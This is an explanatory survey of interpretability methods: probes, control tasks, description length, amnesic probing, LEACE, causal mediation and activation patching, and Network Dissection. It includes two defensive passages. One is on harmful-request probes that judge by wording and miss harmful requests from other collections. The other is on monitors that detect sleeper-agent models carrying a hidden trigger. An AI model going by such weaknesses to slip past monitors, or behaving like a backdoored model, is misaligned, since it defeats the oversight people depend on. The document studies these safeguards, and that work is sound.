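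Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens was often unreliable, especially on models other than GPT-2. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a separate linear translation for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix W. This improves the predictions, but like a probe, the tuned lens includes a trained component, so researchers have to ask how much of the result comes from the translation rather than the model.

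## Does a probe's accuracy describe the model or the probe?

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it can score well even if the model it examines contributes little. If a layer's vectors still identify the words of a sentence, a large enough probe with enough labeled examples can learn almost any task from them. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to label parts of speech from ELMo's second layer, and it labeled 96.6% of words correctly. They also passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, which had learned nothing about context. A linear probe on this network's output scored 96.3%, so accuracy alone barely distinguished the trained layer from the random network.

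### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang suspected that accuracy was hiding a difference, so they measured how well each probe could memorize. Their control task replaces the real labels with random ones. A program draws a label for each distinct word and keeps it wherever the word occurs. For "the dog chased the cat", the result might be:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | article | verb |
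| dog | noun | article |
| chased | verb | noun |
| the | article | verb |
| cat | noun | article |

In "the cat slept", "the" is again a verb and "cat" an article. No rule of grammar predicts these labels. The probe can only work out which word a vector stands for and recall that word's label, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

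selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows percentages for probes on ELMo's first layer, with 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons improved accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorize. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduced accuracy. The most popular way to restrain a probe did not help. This was dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

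The problem was worse when the probe had to find the word that each word depends on in the parse tree. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task. A simpler probe with a single learned matrix scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. Hewitt and Liang thought a less selective probe could still be the right choice here, because the simpler one seemed to miss some information about syntax.

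Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. These are the results of the linear probe for parts of speech:

| Representation | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent layer with random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes are more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggested that words are easier to recognize in layer 1 because it is closer to the basic word vectors, so the probe can memorize each word's usual part of speech. In layer 2, the probe has to rely more on information the network has computed from the sentence. This would also explain why layer 2 differs from the random network in selectivity despite their similar accuracy. But selectivity rises whenever a layer makes words harder to recognize, even if the layer contains no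 more information about grammar, so layer 2's higher selectivity does not prove that it represents parts of speech better.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used an idea from data compression to measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. That is 2 bits when p is 1/4, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and almost none when p is close to 1.

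Bob does not have a trained probe at the start, so in the version called the online code they train one along the way:

1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without using a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

The total length is

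L = t₁ × log₂ K − Σ over later blocks of log₂ p(labels in the block | their vectors)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p comes from the probe trained on all earlier blocks.

Suppose there are eight words and four possible labels. The table compares a representation in which the labels follow a clear pattern with one in which the pattern is obscure. The probabilities are those assigned to the correct label for each word.

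| Words | Clear pattern | Obscure pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | no probe, 4 bits | no probe, 4 bits |
| 3 and 4 | probability 1/2, 2 bits | probability 1/4, 4 bits |
| 5 to 8 | probability 0.9, 0.6 bits | probability 1/2, 4 bits |
| Total | 6.6 bits | 12 bits |

After training on all eight words, both probes might label new words with the same accuracy. The second code is still longer because its probe needed more examples to learn the pattern. Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and so penalizes complicated probes directly. The two kinds of code gave similar results.

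They repeated the control task with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's basic word vectors, this probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Yet the random labels took 302 kilobits to send with the online code, and the real ones took 173. On layer 1, the random labels took 515 kilobits and the real ones took 96.

For the real labels, layer 2 had a description length of 115 kilobits, longer than layer 1's. Layer 1 is therefore better by this measure, although layer 2 was better by selectivity. The measures disagree because a layer's description length is shorter when it makes labels easy to learn from any clue, including the identity of the word. Accuracy could not show which layer was better, since their ranking changed with the random starting point of the probe's training.

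Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in every layer above them. The table gives layer 1 results on five edge-probing tasks, with description lengths computed by online coding.

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 27 | 35 |
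| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |

For parts of speech, the accuracies on the trained and random networks differ by 2.1 points, but the random network's code is 53% longer. With the variational code, the gap is smaller, at 31%. Accuracy also looks more informative when errors are counted, because the probe on the random network makes almost twice as many. Coding the labels from the word vectors alone took 462 kilobits, so even random mixing of context made the labels much easier to learn.

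### Can a representation contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a representation that contains grammar and a probe that learns it. They defined probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

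I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one has the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss in bits cannot be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and a probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the representation held at least about 3.38 bits of information about the label. A better probe can only bring the estimate closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues advised using the best probe available, however complex.

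Their next step casts doubt on probing itself. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and processing cannot add information about the labels. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them, which means that BERT loses no information either:

I(T; sentence) = I(T; BERT's vectors for the sentence)

The same reasoning applies to any random network that gives every sentence different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore measure how strongly English sentences determine the labels, but would show nothing about BERT.

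The usual reply is that ease of extraction is what matters. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. A network's later layers can do only limited computation, so they also benefit from information that is easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and urged researchers to define ease of extraction precisely. Counting the probe's layers is not enough, because even one hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if it has enough neurons. Description length is one possible definition.

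"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (2020) compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In principle, BERT should never do worse, since its vectors identify the word and therefore also determine the fastText vector. But for parts of speech, BERT came out ahead in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. The probes, trained on limited data, did not extract all the information in BERT's vectors. For the types of links in a parse tree, which depend more on context, BERT was ahead in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the link type.

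Pimentel and colleagues also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorizing, since learning a language includes learning individual words. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that the probe with a hidden layer often mislabeled names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that it was combining separate clues in a way that misrepresented what ELMo had learned. Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the same mistakes that researchers needed an even better probe.

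Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction by splitting the probe's loss into parts:

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + distance between the probe's predictions and the best possible ones

A low loss alone does not show whether the representation is informative or the probe fits the task well. Hewitt and Liang corrected for this by randomizing the labels. Pimentel and colleagues instead kept the labels and replaced the representation, for example with fastText vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz proved that if the randomization is perfect and both methods use the loss, the two methods' errors differ only by terms that do not affect the choice of probe.

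Zhu and Rudzicz also tested more than 10,000 probe settings on multilingual BERT and reported that the two methods "highly agree". The rank correlations between the methods were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz considered these high because the accuracy and loss versions of a single method had similar correlations with each other, from 0.06 to 0.18. Still, correlations this low mean the two methods would often select different probes.

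The proof also assumes that the random labels are unrelated to the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's control task, the label depends on the word, which the representation usually identifies. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. A control score therefore depends on both the representation and the probe's ability to memorize.

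### Test words that the probe already knows

The test data may be part of the problem. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with grammatical labels, a probe could label 97.1% of the test words by memorizing their training labels.

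When Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these words from the test, the difference in accuracy between trained and random networks grew. On the full test, a probe with one hidden layer scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on a randomly initialized copy. On the remaining words, it scored 84% and 49%. They concluded that ordinary probes can distinguish trained from random networks if the test is good enough, and that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets.

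This did not work for every task. A linear probe trained to predict whether two words in the Penn Treebank are linked in the parse tree scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the random copy, even after the repeated items were removed. The comparison also depends on the choice of random network, since a fully random BERT is easier to beat than the random networks in the ELMo experiments, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

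### Probes for harmful requests

A probe can also learn patterns that occur only in its training dataset, which is a practical danger when developers use probes to detect harmful requests to a language model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on the last-layer vector of each request's last token, using one collection of harmless requests and one of harmful ones.

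The probes correctly classified 98.8% to 100% of new requests from the same collections. On two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, which contained only harmful requests, they classified most requests as harmless. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench, and it was below 25% in 21 of the 28 combinations of model, training data and test collection. Because the probes used a fixed cutoff, some of the drop could come from a shift in all the scores, which a new cutoff might correct.

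Further tests suggested that the probes relied heavily on wording. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar collections, usually scoring above 95%. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, accuracy on two of the collections rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

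### Validating probes as monitors

A probe can be useful as an alarm even if nobody knows how the model uses the information it detects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues used short exchanges in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average representations:

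u = average representation for "yes" − average representation for "no"

score = h · u

Here h is the representation of a new prompt's last token. A random prompt with the trigger had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a random prompt without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the trigger changed the representations so strongly that many directions would have separated the two groups. That makes the result weaker evidence that the method would detect harmful behavior nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

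Researchers still use control tasks to validate probes, but they adapt the tasks to the shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models with 7 and 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied a representation from the reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe then predicted this outcome from the representation alone. Averaged over 25 tasks, the probe ranked a random success above a random failure with probability 0.84 for Llama 3.1 and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5.

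Representations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probes might have learned only to recognize a token's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the outcomes among representations at the same position and trained control probes on the result. The control probes scored only 0.55 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so position explained little of the original probes' success. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each original probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes nearly always did better than chance, but their average scores fell to 0.66 and 0.63, so a probe validated on one kind of problem would be a much weaker monitor on another.

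Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks, using the simplest probe that works, and checking whether results hold across random seeds and data splits. They consider probes suitable for finding sensitive information in a model and for flagging cases for closer inspection. They advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe or treating a probe's low accuracy as proof that the model lacks the information.

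## Changing internal states to find out what the model uses

Control tasks and description length help separate what a probe has learned from what a representation contains, but they do not show whether the model uses the information. A probe applies its own weights to a layer's output, so it may rely on numbers that the model's next layer, which has different weights, does not use.

Suppose a model represents a verb as (3, 4), where the first number is positive for past tense and negative for present. The next layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 2, then adds the results to get 8. A probe can identify the tense perfectly from the first number, but changing the 3 to −3 leaves the output at 8, so the model does not use the tense information.

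### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained networks can encode properties that are useless for their task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every pair, so it could not help predict the answer. They called this a control dataset and built two more, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

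The table shows how accurately probes identified each property in one of the recurrent networks, in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained on control dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes could not succeed by memorizing words, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the scores for tense dropped to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and still almost equal.

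The control datasets probably still contained some present-tense sentences, because the program that sorted sentences by tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the answer. The probes detected it less well in networks with smaller representations, which have less room for irrelevant information.

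### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's representations and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from a layer's vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses from every vector. If the property has many labels, the probe uses one direction for each.
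3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure its word predictions.

The removal procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If w is a direction of length 1, each removal changes a vector h to

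h′ = h − (h · w) × w

For the vector (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the dot product is 3, so the result is (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). This removes the tense and leaves the second number unchanged.

Any damage to the vectors might harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. They then gave the model the correct labels for the missing property as extra input and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could account for the loss.

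The table shows results for the last layer of the smaller BERT, in percent. The words to predict were visible in the input, so the unaltered model got 94% of them right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
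| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use it in earlier layers. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was 0.085, which is close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a high probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the information.

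The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence. BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing random directions was almost as harmful, and when BERT had to predict hidden words, both kinds of removal reduced its accuracy from 57% to 4.7%.

Part of speech mattered mainly for predicting function words. In a test with hidden words and 12 part-of-speech labels, removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy from 82% to 17% for determiners, such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In one sentence, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" after the removal.

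Part of speech also mattered most in different layers from those probing had suggested. Tenney and colleagues had placed it in the early layers of the larger BERT. With the words visible, removing it from the smaller BERT reduced accuracy most in layer 11 of 12, by 41 points.

### More precise removal

A probe may rely on more than the property it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose that past-tense verbs in the probe's training data also tend to have a high second number. Training might then produce the direction (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with (3, 4) is 5, so removing this direction means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0, 0). This also erases the second number, which the model does use,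 so its predictions get worse even though it never used tense.

Random directions are a poor check for this error because they are unlikely to line up with useful information in the same way. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, INLP removed more useful information as the property became more strongly correlated with the model's task, until the model could only guess.

Later methods remove less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every label has the same average vector:

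average of h for label k = average of h over all words, for every k

Removing the differences between the averages is therefore enough, and the method does this with the smallest possible change to the vectors. Erasing 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360. For each label, a simpler method called mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other words to the average of the words with that label.

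In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments for three properties. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, in percent, after each property was removed, with the accuracy after removing random directions in parentheses.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
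| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

Random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties with INLP, but for none of them with the newer methods. BERT still seems to use grammatical relations to predict words, but removing them lowers its score by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. INLP's results also vary by chance, and the repeated experiment needed more projections than the original, which may explain why random removal was so much more harmful in the repeat.

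Precise removal also makes it possible to erase a property from every layer. Doing this with INLP would turn a model's output into gibberish. *LEACE* reports erasing part of speech from every layer of models with up to 30 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random removal had no effect. In the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 obtained by predicting words from their frequencies alone, so the removal probably disrupted more than the model's use of part of speech.

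LEACE was still a standard tool in November 2026, when *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used it as its main method of removing information. The paper points out that a linear score can still help distinguish two groups whose average scores are equal. For example, if nouns score −1, −1 and 2 and verbs all score 0, both groups average 0, but a random noun scores lower than a verb two times out of three. LEACE may also leave information that only a nonlinear classifier could extract.

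### Causal mediation analysis

Amnesic probing changes a whole layer, so it cannot identify the neurons or attention heads that carry an effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) identified those that carry effects on gendered pronouns in GPT-2. Their method comes from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In GPT-2, a changed word corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

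One prompt was "The nurse said that". The measure y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so y was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Vig and colleagues treat the total effect as a measure of gender bias, but part of it reflects ordinary grammar. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have y = 1 for the original prompt, but its total effect would still be 12.1 if it responded to "man" as the tested model did.

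For a component z, they split the effect by mixing the two runs:

direct effect = y(man, with z as it was for nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with z as it was for man) / y(nurse) − 1

Suppose copying one neuron's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run raises y from 0.14 to 0.28. The neuron's indirect effect is the proportional increase, which is 1. If copying its "nurse" activation into the "man" run lowers y from 13.1 to 12.6, the direct effect is the proportional increase from 0.14 to 12.6, which is 89. These sum to 90 rather than the total effect of 92.6 because the network is nonlinear. For GPT-2's attention heads, the sum was close to the total effect.

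To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They swapped "she" for "he" and copied attention weights between the runs. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 heads produced as much of the swap's effect as all 144 together, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the person who fit the stereotype, and another attended to the other person.

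The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. About 4% of the neurons in the small GPT-2 were enough to match the full effect, and more than half of these were in the word vectors or the first layer. The neurons' separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, but changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of it.

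The table shows the average total effect by model size. The pronoun sentences come from a published collection called Winobias.

| Model | Parameters | Pronoun sentences | Profession prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 with random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Distilled GPT-2 | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.9 |
| Small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 116.0 |
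| Large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.9 |
| Extra-large | 1.5 billion | 1.05 | 225.2 |

The effect mostly grew with model size on the pronoun sentences, but on the profession prompts it was clearly larger only in the largest model. Vig and colleagues had left out pronoun sentences with negative or very small effects, which raised the averages. With those sentences included, the effect still rose from 0.12 in the small model to 0.66 in the largest.

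### What an intervention can prove

If changing an activation changes the output, the activation can affect the output. It may not do so in normal operation, because the intervention could put the network into a state that no input produces.

This can happen even in the first film-review network, where neurons A and B are never active together. A review with three praising words and one insult gives A and B activations of (1, 0), and one with three praising words and four insults gives (0, 1). Copying A's activation from the favorable review into the unfavorable one produces (1, 1), which no review can produce. The output rises from −3 to −1, correctly showing that A adds 2. But if a later neuron responded only when A and B were both active, the copying would activate it for the first time, and the researcher might mistake its effect for A's normal role.

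Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that for almost any shape natural representations form, copying individual coordinates between them will produce unnatural ones. They also measured how far three common kinds of intervention shifted representations away from natural ones. A shift is harmless to claims about behavior if it has no effect on the rest of the network, but harmful if it activates a pathway the model does not normally use, especially when that pathway produces the output the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a training objective that keeps altered representations close to natural ones, but they describe this only as a first step.

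An intervention can also miss a component that the model uses. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and another adds 2 only when the first head is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by only 1, so that head looks much less important than it is. Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively with this problem in mind.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a case in GPT-2 small. In a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", certain attention heads copy the name that appears only once, "Anna", to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, backup heads that normally do not copy the name took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same for whole attention layers, where removing one made another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which teaches a network to cope with missing parts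 and might otherwise have explained the behavior.

Removed information can also reappear in later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes for it on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. So if an early removal has little effect on word prediction, BERT may have rebuilt the information from what was left.

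One remedy is to remove the main components first and then look for others whose removal has become more harmful. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that Gong and colleagues do this. It treats the size of an intervention as a dose. Replacing an activation with zero may push it much further from its usual range than replacing it with its average, so two ablations of the same component can be very different experiments.

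When an intervention improves a model, the effect is harder to explain as damage. Vig and colleagues cite a 2018 example in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust the internal states of a recurrent language model. The model then made fewer errors in matching verbs to their subjects.

### Activation patching in 2025 and 2026

The computation behind the indirect effect became known as activation patching. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as the starting point of the dominant approach to finding circuits. To save time, researchers often estimate its results with gradients. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) judges these estimates by how well they match actual patching, and notes that patching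 itself is sensitive to choices such as the second prompt and the output metric.

In a single experiment, patching can now show the difference between what a model encodes and what it uses. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Linear probes distinguished questions with such a requirement from versions without it 94.5% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% of the time in GPT-OSS-20B.

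Li and colleagues then copied the last token's representation from a prompt that stated the requirement into the run on the original question. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but hardly changed them in GPT-OSS-20B, so a probe score of 88% did not guarantee that patching would work. The two versions of each question differ in wording, so the probes may have detected more than the requirement itself. The patch also replaced only one token's representation in one layer, and GPT-OSS-20B might use the information at other tokens or layers.

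Palit and colleagues found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B. Removing internal features that contributed only to a probe's toxicity score cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the next word changed that word every time but barely affected the toxicity score. For truthfulness, however, removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of prompts. The experiment tested only one word at a time, so a feature that didn't affect the next word could still influence later text.

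## Matching neurons and directions to human concepts

Changing a neuron's activation can show that the neuron affects the output, but not what it responds to. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collected the pictures that activated it most and looked for a common feature. This took time for each neuron, and the answer depended on who looked at the pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the process by measuring how well the image regions that activate a neuron match regions that people have labeled.

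### Network Dissection

The method needs photographs with a name for every region. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections, which gave them 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. A neuron in an image model has an activation at every position in a picture. For each neuron, they took these steps:

1. Run all the photographs through the network and record the neuron's activations.
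2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge the neuron's coarse activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels labeled for each concept.

The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = pixels that are both marked and labeled / pixels that are marked, labeled or both

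Suppose a neuron marks 60 pixels in a photograph, lamps cover 100 pixels, and 40 pixels are in both. The union is 60 + 100 − 40 = 120 pixels, so the score for "lamp" is 40/120 = 0.33. The score covers the whole collection of photographs, so if the neuron also marks 80 pixels in a photograph without lamps, the score drops to 40/200 = 0.20.

A neuron gets the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since marked and labeled areas of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels. It is strict for concepts that cover very large areas, because a neuron that marks 0.5% of all pixels can score at most about 0.02 for a concept that covers a quarter of them. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of named neurons but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

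Human raters checked the automatic names for neurons in a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, that was trained to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In its last convolutional layer, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 neurons. Raters accepted the automatic name for 71% of these neurons and a name written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because the image collection had too few labels for the simple patterns that early layers respond to.

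Of the network designs compared, ResNet's neurons matched the most distinct concepts, followed by those of VGG, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a scene requires recognizing several objects in it. A network trained to add color to gray photographs had almost no neurons that matched colors.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They replaced the human labels with a program that outlines and names the objects in any picture. The 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colors. One neuron responded to airplanes, although the training labels only named places, such as "runway" and "hangar". Its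 IoU was only 0.09, but a cutoff on its activation distinguished ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, almost any neuron or mixture of neurons might match one by chance. An influential 2013 paper had reported that single neurons were no more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces its 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them. The rotation loses no information, and the next layer can undo it, so the network's answers stay the same. But the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. The matches therefore depend on something special about the neurons, although a network can be accurate without neurons that match concepts. Batch normalization, a common training aid that rescales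 activations, also greatly reduced the number of matched concepts, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Switching concepts off

A high overlap shows that a neuron is active where there are trees, but it doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to represent trees. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether image generators use neurons in this way. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from photographs. The generator learns to fool the second network.

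The researchers matched the generator's neurons to objects in the finished pictures, then forced sets of neurons off or on:

effect = share of pixels showing trees with the neurons on − share with the neurons off

If trees cover 30% of the pixels with the neurons on and 5% with them off, the neurons' effect on trees is 25 percentage points. Most objects depended on more than one neuron, so the researchers searched for the set of neurons with the largest effect.

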